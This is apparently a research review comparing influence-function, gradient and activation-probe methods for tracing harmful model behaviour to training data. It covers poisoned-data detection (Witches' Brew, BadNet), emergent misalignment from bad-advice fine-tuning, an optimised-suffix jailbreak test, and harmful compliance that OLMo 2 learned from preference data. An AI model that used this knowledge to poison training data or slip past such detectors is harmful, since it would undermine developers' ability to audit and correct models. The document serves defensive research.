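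It is less clear how much the influence scores contribute to IF-Guide's results. IF-Guide and the Detoxify filter select text differently, but they also treat it differently, since IF-Guide penalises tokens and the filter removes examples. Penalising tokens selected by Detoxify would separate the two effects. Scores from Pythia-160M worked almost as well on larger models as the larger models' own scores did, which suggests that the scores mostly reflect which text is toxic, and not much that is particular to one model's training. The Pythia-160M scores took 7.5 hours to compute, compared with 145 for Llama 3.2 1B, though part of that saving came from lower numerical precision and batching.

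### Poisoned training data

Data is poisoned when someone tampers with training examples to make the model misbehave on certain inputs. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested attribution methods on ResNet-18 image classifiers. The query was a single test image that the poisoned classifier got wrong. The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each. The table gives precision, then recall, for EK-FAC, TRAK and Δ-Influence on three kinds of poison.

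| Dataset and poison | Poisoned share | TRAK | EK-FAC | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Frequency Trigger | 1% | 1.4%, 71% | 2.9%, 100% | 13.3%, 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 1% | 1.0%, 50% | 0.8%, 17% | 3.3%, 19% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 1% | 1.9%, 94% | 2.8%, 67% | 17.6%, 99% |
| CIFAR-100, Frequency Trigger | 0.25% | 0.5%, 97% | 0.9%, 97% | 2.9%, 100% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.25% | 0.2%, 48% | 0.4%, 47% | 2.1%, 62% |
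| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 0.7% | 1.4%, 100% | 3.2%, 70% | 37.3%, 97% |

On the CIFAR-10 version of Witches' Brew, TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than flagging images at random. In other cases they found most of the poison, but only by also flagging many clean images. In the first row, EK-FAC caught all 500 poisoned images (100% recall) but flagged about 17,000 images, a third of the dataset, to do so (2.9% precision).

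Δ-Influence measures how the same EK-FAC scores change when the query changes. It pairs the misclassified image with a random label and also blurs, rotates or recolours it. The scores of poisoned images drop sharply under nearly every change, because the altered query no longer shows the behaviour that the poison caused. The scores of clean images change with no consistent pattern. The method flags a training image only if its score falls by more than a threshold under almost all of the changes.

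Changing the label is another form of contrast, equivalent to subtracting the query gradient for the wrong label from the one for a random label. This reverses the usual sign, which is why the method looks for a drop. Changing only the label found nearly as much of the poison as the full method, and sometimes more, but with a precision of at most 6.3%. Altering the image as well removed many of the false positives.

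Using several queries also helped. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in which 10% of the training images were poisoned, EK-FAC's precision on BadNet was 22.1% with one misclassified test image as the query and 26.6% with ten. Requiring a training image to score highly against nearly all ten queries raised precision to 48.9%, about the same as Δ-Influence with one query. A developer studying a language model can usually collect many examples of an unwanted behaviour, so this approach is easy to adopt. The thresholds may be harder to set, because Li and colleagues tuned the detection methods on a small validation set, and a developer who doesn't know what the poison looks like would have trouble building one.

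They also tried a known poisoned training image as the query instead of a misclassified test image. On CIFAR-100 this found 84% of the Witches' Brew poison instead of 62%. On CIFAR-10 it found only 8%, and the attack still worked every time after retraining. DABUF also uses flagged training examples as queries, so it could fail in the same way, though an image classifier with hidden poison is very different from a chat model with openly harmful answers.

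*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2026) applied a related idea to language models. The method reverses the meaning of the query, for instance by negating a film review. An ordinary training example that made the original answer more likely should then make it less likely. A poisoned example should keep its strong influence, because what the model learned from it doesn't depend on the meaning of the text.

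With T5-small and 1,000 training examples, 3.3% of them poisoned, one rewriting had 100% recall but 3.5% precision because it flagged almost the whole dataset. Li then combined six rewritings in two ways. Flagging the examples whose scores varied most across the rewritings gave 100% recall and 66% precision. Flagging only examples that looked suspicious under several types of rewriting gave 91% recall and 100% precision.

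These figures are impressive, but they are based on 33 poisoned examples. The method relies on the idea that the influence of poisoned examples stays the same when the meaning changes, yet its first rule flags the examples whose influence changes most. The accuracy given for the second rule, 95.0%, is also inconsistent with its precision and recall, which imply an accuracy of 99.7%.

The results on other models were weaker. One 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on maths problems, 1% of which were poisoned. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. On TinyLlama, with 5% of the data poisoned, there wasn't enough memory to use the full set of rewritings. A simple threshold caught all the poisoned examples but flagged about 85% of the data, giving a precision of 5.9%.

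### Activation gradients and outliers

Apart from the comparison of activations in *DATE-LM*, the methods above all use gradients with respect to the model's parameters. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that these gradients are noisy and computationally demanding, and propose representation gradient tracing (RepT). RepT compares examples by their internal activations and by the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations. These activations and gradients are closely related to the two vectors whose product gives a layer's parameter gradient, so RepT keeps much of the same information in far fewer numbers. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million parameter gradients, but only 4,096 activation gradients per token at its output.

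The tests in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* include tracing harmful content and detecting poisoned data, so they again mostly measure how well the method finds examples with a known label. Including the gradient should help separate safe from unsafe advice on the same topic. Two answers about a kitchen fire can have similar activations even if only one is safe, but the gradient also depends on which words each answer trains the model to produce next.

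*Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra and colleagues, ICML 2025) treats detrimental training examples as outliers among the gradients and looks for them with ordinary outlier detection. The method needs no query, so a developer can run it before anyone has noticed a specific bad behaviour. It also avoids inverting the Hessian. The tests included finding mislabelled images and choosing fine-tuning data for language models.

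The method is similar to self-influence, which also picks out examples that fit badly with the rest of the data. It relies on bad examples being rare and unlike the others. Every answer in the career-advice dataset is bad, so only a sensible answer would be an outlier. The method may also flag unusual but valuable examples, such as the only poem in a set of instructions. Because it doesn't use a query, it can't identify which examples caused the particular behaviour a developer wants to fix.

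### When the label is easy to recognise

Planted examples usually come from a different source than the data around them. In the standard version of *DATE-LM*'s task, the ordinary conversations come from UltraChat, while the unsafe examples and the queries come from the same few safety collections. A method could get a perfect score by recognising a text's source, without detecting harm or anything about what the model learned. Using the 8-billion-parameter model's activations gave a score of 0.989 on this version and 0.585 when the data also included safe examples in a similar style, so recognising the source probably explains a good part of the first score. Gradient methods have the same problem when harmful and harmless examples differ in format.

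It helps to match the good and bad examples more closely, as Reddy and colleagues did with secure and insecure code. A simple text-similarity baseline also helps, since an attribution method that can't beat it may just be finding similar text.

Even with perfect matching, the labels can be a poor guide to causes. *DATE-LM* checked that adding the unsafe examples made its models less safe, which shows that the group had an effect but not that every example contributed. In the Witches' Brew experiment on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found the images that made the attack work, despite scoring poorly on detection. It found 19.4% of the poisoned images and had an AUC of 0.38, which is worse than chance. But when Li and colleagues removed the images it had flagged and retrained, the attack stopped working completely. When they instead removed the other 80.6% of the poisoned images, the attack succeeded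 every time.

A detector that found only the other 80.6% would have had much better recall but would have left the attack intact. Telling the two cases apart requires retraining, as Paulo and colleagues did with the career-advice data.

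## Emergent misalignment: which bad examples matter most

In Paulo and colleagues' main experiments, every training answer is bad, so a ranking has to predict which bad answers make the model worse rather than separate bad answers from good ones. Only retraining can show whether its predictions are right.

The experiments use three sets of wrong or unsafe advice, on cars, careers and education, from earlier work on emergent misalignment. Each set has 6,000 answers, with 5,900 used for training and 100 held out. The main model is the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B, with rank-32 LoRA matrices added to every linear layer. Training makes one pass over the data in batches of 16, or about 369 steps.

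Qwen 3 32B judges the answers, and any it scores below 3 out of 9 count as misaligned. Its scores correlate at about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini, a judge from another developer. The 44 test questions fall into three groups: everyday interpersonal advice, the model's persona and worldview, and safety and harm. Misaligned answers are most common in the safety group, which is also the closest to the training data because most of its questions ask for advice.

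Paulo and colleagues scored every training answer with both GradCos and EK-FAC, using the judge-weighted query described earlier. They trained on each filtered dataset twelve times, once for each combination of four random initialisations and three orderings of the data. With ten answers per question, the twelve runs give 5,280 test answers, so sampling noise should typically move the measured rate by less than one percentage point. Differences between training runs add further variation.

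The baseline is WildGuard, which classifies all the bad advice as unsafe. Since its labels are all the same, Paulo and colleagues ranked the answers by the log-probabilities behind the labels, which do vary. If this ranking worked as well as the attribution scores, there would be little reason to compute gradients.

### Removing one end of the ranking

The table shows the misalignment rate after removing a fifth of the career advice (1,180 answers) and retraining. The rate is about 45% with nothing removed, and removing a random fifth barely changes it.

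| Ranking | Top 20% removed | Bottom 20% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | about 40% | almost 55% |
| WildGuard | no clear change | about 47% |

The gap between the two columns is about 15 points for the influence scores and very small for WildGuard. The influence scores also produced the larger gap on the other two datasets. Ranking by answer length or training loss produced little or no gap, so the influence scores are not just picking out long answers or ones the model fits badly.

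Deleting the 1,180 highest-ranked answers still leaves a model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time, so this is a weak repair. The result is more useful as evidence that some bad answers do more harm than others, and that gradients at the final checkpoint carry some information about which ones do the most.

Removing the bottom fifth makes the model considerably more misaligned, even though those examples are bad advice too. The results of training on only a small part of the data help explain why.

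### Training on small parts of the data

Training on 5% of the answers, or 295 of them, was enough to roughly match the misalignment rate of the full dataset. With a random 5%, the rate was slightly higher than with the full dataset. With 5% chosen by score, it ranged from about 20% for the lowest-ranked answers to as much as 60% for the highest-ranked, so even the lowest-ranked answers alone produced a clearly misaligned model. *Concept Influence* found a similar pattern for insecure code, where training on the full dataset gave an "evil" score of roughly 1% and training on a small subset with high influence gave around 10%.

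Training on only 1% of the data produced little misalignment, probably mainly because the training was so short. Fifty-nine answers make only four batches, and the learning rate takes ten steps to warm up. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the selected answers to keep the number of training steps constant, the top 1% produced most of the misalignment of the full dataset, while the bottom 1% barely raised it.

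To check that the ranking is informative in the middle as well as at the ends, they sorted the answers by score, split them into ten equal bins, and trained on each bin separately. Training on the top bin gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth of the data, and the bottom bin about 20 points lower. The rate fell across the whole range, though not at every step. This counts against the idea that the data consist of a few very harmful answers, a few mild ones, and a large uniform middle. The rate also fell across bins ranked by WildGuard, but mostly less steeply.

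These results suggest that once there is enough data to teach the behaviour, the misalignment rate depends more on how bad the answers are on average than on how many there are. If the rate were the average of the rates the ten bins produce separately, and the bins were evenly spaced from 20 points below random to 20 points above, removing the bottom two bins would raise the rate by about 4.4 points and removing the top two would lower it by the same amount. The observed changes were almost 10 points up and 5 points down. Averaging therefore accounts for the effect of removing the top of the ranking, but only about half the effect of removing the bottom.

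A mild answer can then have a negative effect in the leave-$k$-out sense, because removing it would make the model worse, even though training on it alone would misalign a model. A negative score means only that the answer is milder than the rest of the dataset, so the answer may still be unsafe to train on.

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, similarly found that the number of bad examples had little effect in a different dataset, an equal mix of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Deleting a random half of the bad answers lowered the misalignment rate only from 28.5% to 26.3%.

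High-ranked and low-ranked answers differ partly in how well they teach the narrow task. The model gave bad advice in response to about 95% of career questions after training on the full career dataset, and slightly less than 80% after training on only the lowest-ranked 20%. Some of these low-ranked answers therefore teach bad career advice weakly, so it isn't surprising that they also cause less misalignment on other topics. The experiments don't separate this effect from a tendency of some answers to generalise more broadly than others that teach the narrow task equally well.

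### Scores built from the test questions

The query comes from the same 44 questions that Paulo and colleagues used to measure misalignment. The ranking might therefore pick out answers that affect how the model responds to those questions, and be of little use for understanding misalignment in general.

They tested this in two ways. First, they built the query from only 22 or 36 of the questions and measured misalignment on all 44. The relation between an answer's bin and the resulting misalignment hardly changed. This suggests that a query doesn't need all 44 questions, but it isn't a clean test, because at least half of the evaluation questions were still in the query.

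The second test is better. It used one of the three groups of questions to build the query and the other two to measure misalignment. The rankings still predicted which training answers would do more damage, and they were only slightly better when the query and the evaluation came from the same group. For instance, a ranking based on what the model says about humans and AIs also helped predict whether it would give dangerous advice on chest pain.

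The judge is a weaker point because Qwen 3 32B scored both the answers that went into the query and the answers of the retrained models. Any bias it has, such as a preference for polite answers, would distort the ranking and make the filtering look more successful than it was. Its high correlation with GPT-4.1-mini makes a large error of this kind unlikely, unless both judges have the same bias. The questions may matter too. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer prompts substantially shift the rate of emergent misalignment measured on the standard benchmark.

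### Bad advice mixed with good

To rule out the possibility that WildGuard did poorly because it can't judge career advice, Paulo and colleagues trained a model on the half-good, half-bad mix mentioned earlier. On that mix, WildGuard had an AUC of 0.9998 and EK-FAC had 0.9171.

The two methods are best described as tied. The researchers do write that EK-FAC filters the data better, but the margin was small, and elsewhere they describe the methods as changing the misalignment rate equally well.

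A tie is still surprising given the two AUCs, but the cutoff explains much of it. AUC measures the whole ranking, while this test uses only the top fifth. Every answer in WildGuard's top fifth was bad, as were 96% of those in EK-FAC's. Removing these answers leaves data that is 37.5% bad advice with WildGuard and 38.5% with EK-FAC. WildGuard is a much better detector overall, but at this cutoff its advantage is only one percentage point, and a slight tendency to select the more damaging answers would be enough for EK-FAC to make up the difference.

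The result would probably change if more data were removed. If the EK-FAC scores of good and bad answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUC of 0.9171 implies that removing half of the data by EK-FAC score would leave about a sixth of the bad answers, while removing half with the WildGuard classifier would leave almost none. WildGuard is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to remove all the bad advice.

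Paulo and colleagues also trained on only the lowest-ranked fifth of the mixed data. With either ranking method, the model showed no misalignment, even though about 4% of the answers in EK-FAC's selection were bad advice. Training on a random fifth, half of which was bad advice, did misalign the model.

The mixed data are therefore only weak evidence that labels don't reliably identify the examples that cause misalignment. Most of the effect of filtering came from removing bad advice, which both methods did well. The datasets in which every answer is labelled bad provide stronger evidence, because any systematic difference after retraining must come from differences among the bad answers. Labels seem to be a good guide for separating bad examples from good ones, but a poor guide to which bad examples matter most.

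Classifiers do even better in some other mixtures. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026) mixed benign data with data that cause emergent misalignment. An LLM judge filtered the mixture best, followed by a probe (a linear classifier on the model's activations). EK-FAC did worse than both.

### GradCos against EK-FAC

On the three advice datasets, the gap between removing the top-ranked examples and removing the bottom-ranked ones was slightly larger with EK-FAC than with GradCos. Their results were largely similar, and GradCos was much faster to compute, so Paulo and colleagues used it for all their experiments on other models. In 2025, Jaburi and colleagues used bad medical advice in an earlier version of the project. According to Epifano's summary, even the plain dot product matched EK-FAC in that version.

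Both methods look worse in Epifano's own test. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the mix of bad medical advice and chat, then removed groups of 685 training examples and retrained. For each group, he compared the sum of its attribution scores with how much less likely 71 misaligned answers became. The table gives the rank correlations. He used the first ten groups to develop the methods. The other twenty are random groups that he scored only after settling every choice.

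| Method | Ten development groups | Twenty new groups |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| GradCos | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Plain dot product | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | −0.60 | 0.24 |

On the new groups, random scores would fall between −0.44 and 0.44 95% of the time, so none of these methods did detectably better than chance, and the order of EK-FAC and GradCos is not evidence that either is better. The high figures in the first column are also less impressive than they look, because six of the ten development groups were slices of a preliminary gradient ranking and so differed much more than random groups do.

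This is consistent with the filtering results, because a method can find the extremes without being able to rank typical groups. Random groups of 685 examples contain nearly the same amount of bad advice and have nearly the same average score, so there is little difference for any method to predict. The measurement was also noisy, and 67 of the 71 misaligned answers were replies to a single question about gender roles. Paulo and colleagues instead compared the two ends of the ranking, where the differences are largest.

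Together, these comparisons give no strong reason to spend extra compute on the curvature correction when looking for the worst examples in a fine-tuning set. They do not cover pretraining data or models trained without LoRA.

### Whether one model's scores work for another

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten more models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with about one to 14 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned after training on the bad advice. For each model, removing the top 20% of examples by its own GradCos scores led to a lower misalignment rate than removing the bottom 20%. The gap between the two rates was sometimes smaller than for OLMo, but for most models it was larger than the gap with WildGuard.

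The models' scores agreed only partly on which answers were worst. On the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. Agreement varied more on the career and education advice, where some pairs of models had negative correlations. Scores from two training runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, which is roughly the most one could expect from two different models.

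The retraining results were more encouraging than the correlations. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B, removing the highest-ranked examples still generally left OLMo less misaligned than removing the lowest-ranked. But OLMo's own scores worked best: removing the examples they ranked highest left it the least misaligned, and removing those they ranked lowest left it the most misaligned. The same was generally true when the team filtered training data for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

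Borrowing scores from a model in the same family didn't reliably help. The best borrowed scores for a Llama or Qwen model sometimes came from another family, and good transfer from one model to another didn't guarantee good transfer in the other direction. There was also no simple pattern by size within the Qwen families. This makes it hard to predict which small model would be a good stand-in for a large one.

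Reddy and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their experiment on insecure code, though they changed a different part of the procedure. They kept the same model for computing gradients but used another model's harmful answers as the query instead of its own. With gradients from the misaligned Mistral model, using Qwen's answers lowered the AUC only from 0.865 to 0.832. With gradients from the misaligned Qwen model, using Mistral's answers lowered it from 0.604 to 0.247. An AUC of 0.247 means that the ranking was reversed, with secure code scoring higher than insecure code in about three out of four pairs.

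The signal also depended on the model being misaligned already. Gradients from the original models, before any training on insecure code, gave an AUC of 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. A developer couldn't have used these scores to spot the insecure code before training on it.

Yet in another experiment by Reddy and colleagues, scores from a small model that had not been misaligned did help other models. They used Qwen 3 0.6B to compare the gradients of Tulu 3, a large public fine-tuning dataset, with those of unsafe answers from a separate safety dataset. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients best matched those of the unsafe answers and trained three larger models on the rest. The table shows the success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request.

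| Model trained | All of Tulu 3 | Filtered by an LLM judge | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general loss of safety leaves a signal that many models share, while the link between insecure code and unrelated harmful answers is more indirect and specific to one model. That seems plausible, but they didn't filter the data with each model's own gradients, so it is unclear how much less effective filtering was with another model's scores.

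### What the highest-ranked answers have in common

Knowing what makes some bad answers worse than others could give developers a simple rule to use instead of gradients. Paulo and colleagues had an LLM judge rate how wrong each answer was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the error was, and how confident the answer sounded. Answers ranked high by influence tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings also changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence.

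The answers at the two ends of the EK-FAC ranking do look different. Near the top, one tells a mobile developer interested in research to wait for NASA to invite him to be a lead scientist. Another tells a would-be programmer to learn only outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting. Near the bottom, one recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for advanced training in project management. Another suggests that a business analyst moving into sales read about negotiation and practise pitches with friends, which is quite reasonable advice.

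The ranking may mostly separate absurd advice from advice that is merely unhelpful. If so, a judge with a better rubric might do just as well, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that there could be better measures of harmfulness than WildGuard. But the examples don't fit this reading perfectly. Several of the top ten and two of the bottom ten tell the user not to bother with courses or formal training, and it isn't obvious from reading them why some rank high and others low.

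Epifano found some evidence that severity matters in experiments that replaced bad answers with correct ones instead of deleting them. Correcting the quarter of the bad medical answers that a judge rated most harmful lowered the misalignment rate by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter. The extra benefit was 2.2 points with a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and was not measurable on risky financial advice. Judge-rated severity is therefore part of the explanation in some datasets, but apparently not in all.

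In *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) argue that the spread of misalignment depends on the structure of the dataset and on how difficult the task is for the model. They found more misalignment when the training and test prompts had a similar underlying structure, and when the prompts left more room for coherent harmful answers. If they are right, the same bad advice could do more damage in one dataset, or to one model, than in another, so rating answers individually would not fully reproduce the ranking.

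## Alternatives that read activations instead of gradients

Two of the methods compared so far did well without gradients. Comparing activations beat almost every gradient method in *DATE-LM*, and a probe beat EK-FAC when Lee and colleagues filtered out data that cause emergent misalignment. Activations are the numbers each layer of a model passes on as it processes text, a few thousand per token in a model of this size. Reading them takes one forward pass, with no backward pass or curvature matrix.

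These methods assume that a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy corresponds roughly to one direction in the activations. To find it, one collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Chen and colleagues (2025) called this direction a persona vector. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure can start from just a description of the trait in ordinary language. Projecting a text's activations onto the vector gives a single number for how strongly the trait is present.

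### From influence functions to a probe

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues use such a direction as the target of an influence function. They argue that a single output is a poor query for a broad trait because its gradient also reflects everything else in the text. One test answer recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced it to clusters of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the target was the direction for "evil", the top clusters were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

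Write $v$ for the direction, $a(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer on a test input $x$, and $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$ for the strength of the trait. The score of a training example $z$ is

$$\text{Influence}_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} g_z.$$

This is the usual influence formula except for the query. The minus sign keeps the score positive for examples that promote the trait, because $f_v$ rises with the trait, while the loss on a harmful output falls as that output becomes more likely. The published formula omits the sign. Parameters above the chosen layer can't affect $f_v$, so with layer-by-layer EK-FAC they add nothing to the score. An example that trained only the later layers to turn the same internal state into harmful words would score zero.

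This takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence score. Kowal and colleagues simplify it in four steps so that it needs only forward passes. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activations on $x$ with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta f_v(x) = J_x^\top v$, and the part of $g_z$ that matters here is $J_z^\top \nabla_a L(z)$, where $\nabla_a L(z)$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations.

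1. *Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix.* The score becomes $-v^\top M\, \nabla_a L(z)$, with $M = J_x J_z^\top$. This gives up the curvature correction.
2. *Replace $M$ with the identity matrix.* $M$ converts a push on the activations for the training example into the movement it causes on the test input. Without it the score is $-v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$, and the test input has dropped out. The assumption is now that whatever an example teaches carries over in full, and in the same direction, to every other prompt.
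3. *Replace the gradient with a difference of activations.* Training moves the model from the answer $y'$ it would have given towards the training answer $y$, so the change in activations from $y'$ to $y$ should point roughly the way that lowers the loss. This gives $v \cdot [a(y) - a(y')]$, which Chen and colleagues call the projection difference. It gives up the information about which words the model still has to learn.
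4. *Drop the model's own answer.* What remains is $v \cdot a(y)$, the vector filter. It saves generating an answer to every training prompt, but the score no longer depends on what the model already does.

Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer can change the ranking a lot. Suppose one training prompt asks for a villain's speech. The training answer has a projection of 6 on the "evil" direction, but the model's own speech would have 5.5, so the model has little left to learn from it. Another training answer gives bad medical advice and has a projection of 4, while the model's own answer would have 0. The vector filter ranks the speech first, but the projection difference ranks the advice first, at 4 against 0.5.

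Kowal and colleagues describe the shortcuts as first-order approximations of their method. But nothing limits the error in the last three steps, and $M$ is unlikely to be close to the identity when the training and test prompts have little in common. The case for the shortcuts therefore depends on experiments.

### Tests on half-benign data and on real conversations

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice, and school maths problems with faulty reasoning. Half of the examples in each dataset were benign. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the top or the bottom of the ranking, retrained, and had an LLM judge rate the model for "evil" and sycophancy from 0 to 100. Their influence functions used EK-FAC on the attention layers, and the query was the average gradient of the answers the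 judge had rated most evil.

For "evil" in Qwen, filtering with Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The two shortcuts did better than influence functions where the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the maths data they became unreliable, and the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples. This should be expected when $M$ is set to the identity. A wrong sum doesn't read as evil, so its connection to evil answers must go through the parameters, which the shortcuts ignore.

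The methods ranked differently for sycophancy, with the projection difference first on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting its own answer helped isolate the examples that would make it more sycophantic. In Llama, influence functions did worse than the vector methods for both traits. However, insecure code didn't misalign Llama at all, so there was no misalignment for any method to explain.

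Since half of each dataset was benign, a method could do well here mainly by separating bad examples from good ones, as with Paulo and colleagues' mixed career advice. The results are weaker evidence about whether a probe can identify which bad examples do the most damage. The choice of query clearly matters a great deal. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions both use gradients and EK-FAC, yet their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 outside the medical data.

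Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on Open Assistant, a public dataset of human-written conversations, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. This was the best result of any method, including the gradient-based ones. It is modest evidence about safety, because the whole effect is under two points on a 100-point scale. A base model may also need very few examples to learn to follow instructions, regardless of which ones are chosen.

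### How much faster the shortcuts are

The table gives the time that *Concept Influence* reports for scoring 1,000 examples, and the time the 5,900 career-advice answers would take at the same rate.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 5,900 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 1.9 hours |
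| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 1.9 hours |

These times exclude estimating the inverse Hessian, so the gap is wider for the first query. But a forward and a backward pass together take only about three times the compute of a forward pass alone, so most of the twentyfold difference must come from how the gradient methods were implemented, for instance from processing one example at a time. Reddy and colleagues' compressed gradients took about 0.03 processor-seconds per example, though with a much smaller model.

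Two hours is manageable for a dataset of a few thousand answers. But the shortcuts also let a developer screen the data before training on it, because they use the model as it was before fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues could not do this with gradients for insecure code.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2's preference data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a behaviour that nobody had introduced deliberately. The Allen Institute for AI had trained OLMo 2 7B with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. To build the pairs, the institute sampled answers from a pool of 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and paired the best answer with one chosen at random from the rest.

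Before DPO, the model refused almost all harmful requests. Afterwards it still refused most, but it sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 real user prompts of this form, with 100 answers each, 7.6% of the answers were harmful. In the 32-billion-parameter version, 25% were. Standard safety tests could easily miss this because they usually present the harmful request by itself.

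The method is a vector filter adapted to preference pairs. Each training pair's vector is the average activations of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. This parallels the DPO gradient, which is also a difference between the two answers. The behaviour's vector comes from 150 artificial prompts that the model refused before DPO but complied with afterwards. For each prompt, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the activations of the refusal from those of the harmful answer, then averaged the 150 results. All the activations come from the checkpoint before DPO. A pair's score is the cosine between its vector and the behaviour's.

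As a check, they added the behaviour vector to the earlier checkpoint's activations as it answered. Its rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction, but hardly changed on requests without one. So the vector captures this particular weakness rather than harmfulness in general. They also used this test to choose the layer.

They compared the probe with two other rankings:

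- *Gradients.* They adapted LESS, the Adam-corrected relative of GradCos, to the DPO loss and kept its original settings. The queries were 150 preference pairs, built from the same prompts as the probe, in which the harmful answer was preferred to a harmless one.
- *An LLM judge.* GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both answers in every pair from 0 to 100, and the score was the difference. Asking it to consider formatting instructions as well didn't help.

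For each ranking, they either removed the top pairs or swapped their labels so that the rejected answer became the preferred one, and then repeated the DPO training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, which was 7.63% with the original data.

| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
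| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, 8% of the data, reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. Swapping works because many of the top pairs are mislabelled, with the preferred answer complying with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refusing. But part of the 78% reduction doesn't depend on the probe, since swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%. Swapping that many pairs also lowered the score on maths problems from 72.5% to 68–69%, whichever ranking was used. Removing pairs had no clear effect on maths or on following instructions.

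The probe's lead depends on how much data one changes. Gradients and the probe each had the lower rate in three of the six interventions. With 3,000 pairs removed, the judge did best and the probe did better only than random removal. On these numbers, someone who wants to delete as little data as possible would choose the judge or gradients.

Oddly, removing more pairs by gradient made the result worse, raising the rate from 3.10% to 5.78%. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for examples less like the query, while similarity of activations reflects meaning and stays reliable further down the list. They may be right, but a second run would make the explanation easier to believe, because their error margins reflect only the choice of test prompts, not the variation between training runs. The rate after random removal ranged from 6.67% to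 8.18%, and the rise after removing more pairs by gradient looks too large to be noise of that size. How well the method works may also depend on the behaviour, as it barely reduced sycophancy in OLMo 3 when Blank, Ying and colleagues tried it in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

The largest reduction came from dropping all the data from particular models. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four language models with the largest share of their preferred answers in the top 3,000 pairs, and removed every pair that included an answer from any of them. With a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 behaviour vectors separately and takes the best match, this lowered the rate to 1.17%, a reduction of 85%. But it also removed far more data, because those four models had written about 93,000 of the preferred answers,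 a quarter of the total. The four models chosen by the judge's ranking had written about 32,000, and dropping them lowered the rate to 3.03%.

### What the cost figures leave out

With the probe, ranking all the pairs took 12 hours on an H100 processor (about $30), compared with 128 hours (about $320) with gradients. The judge cost $500. Goodfire's web account of the study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, puts the probe at a tenth of the cost of the alternatives "once trained", which excludes the cost of training it.

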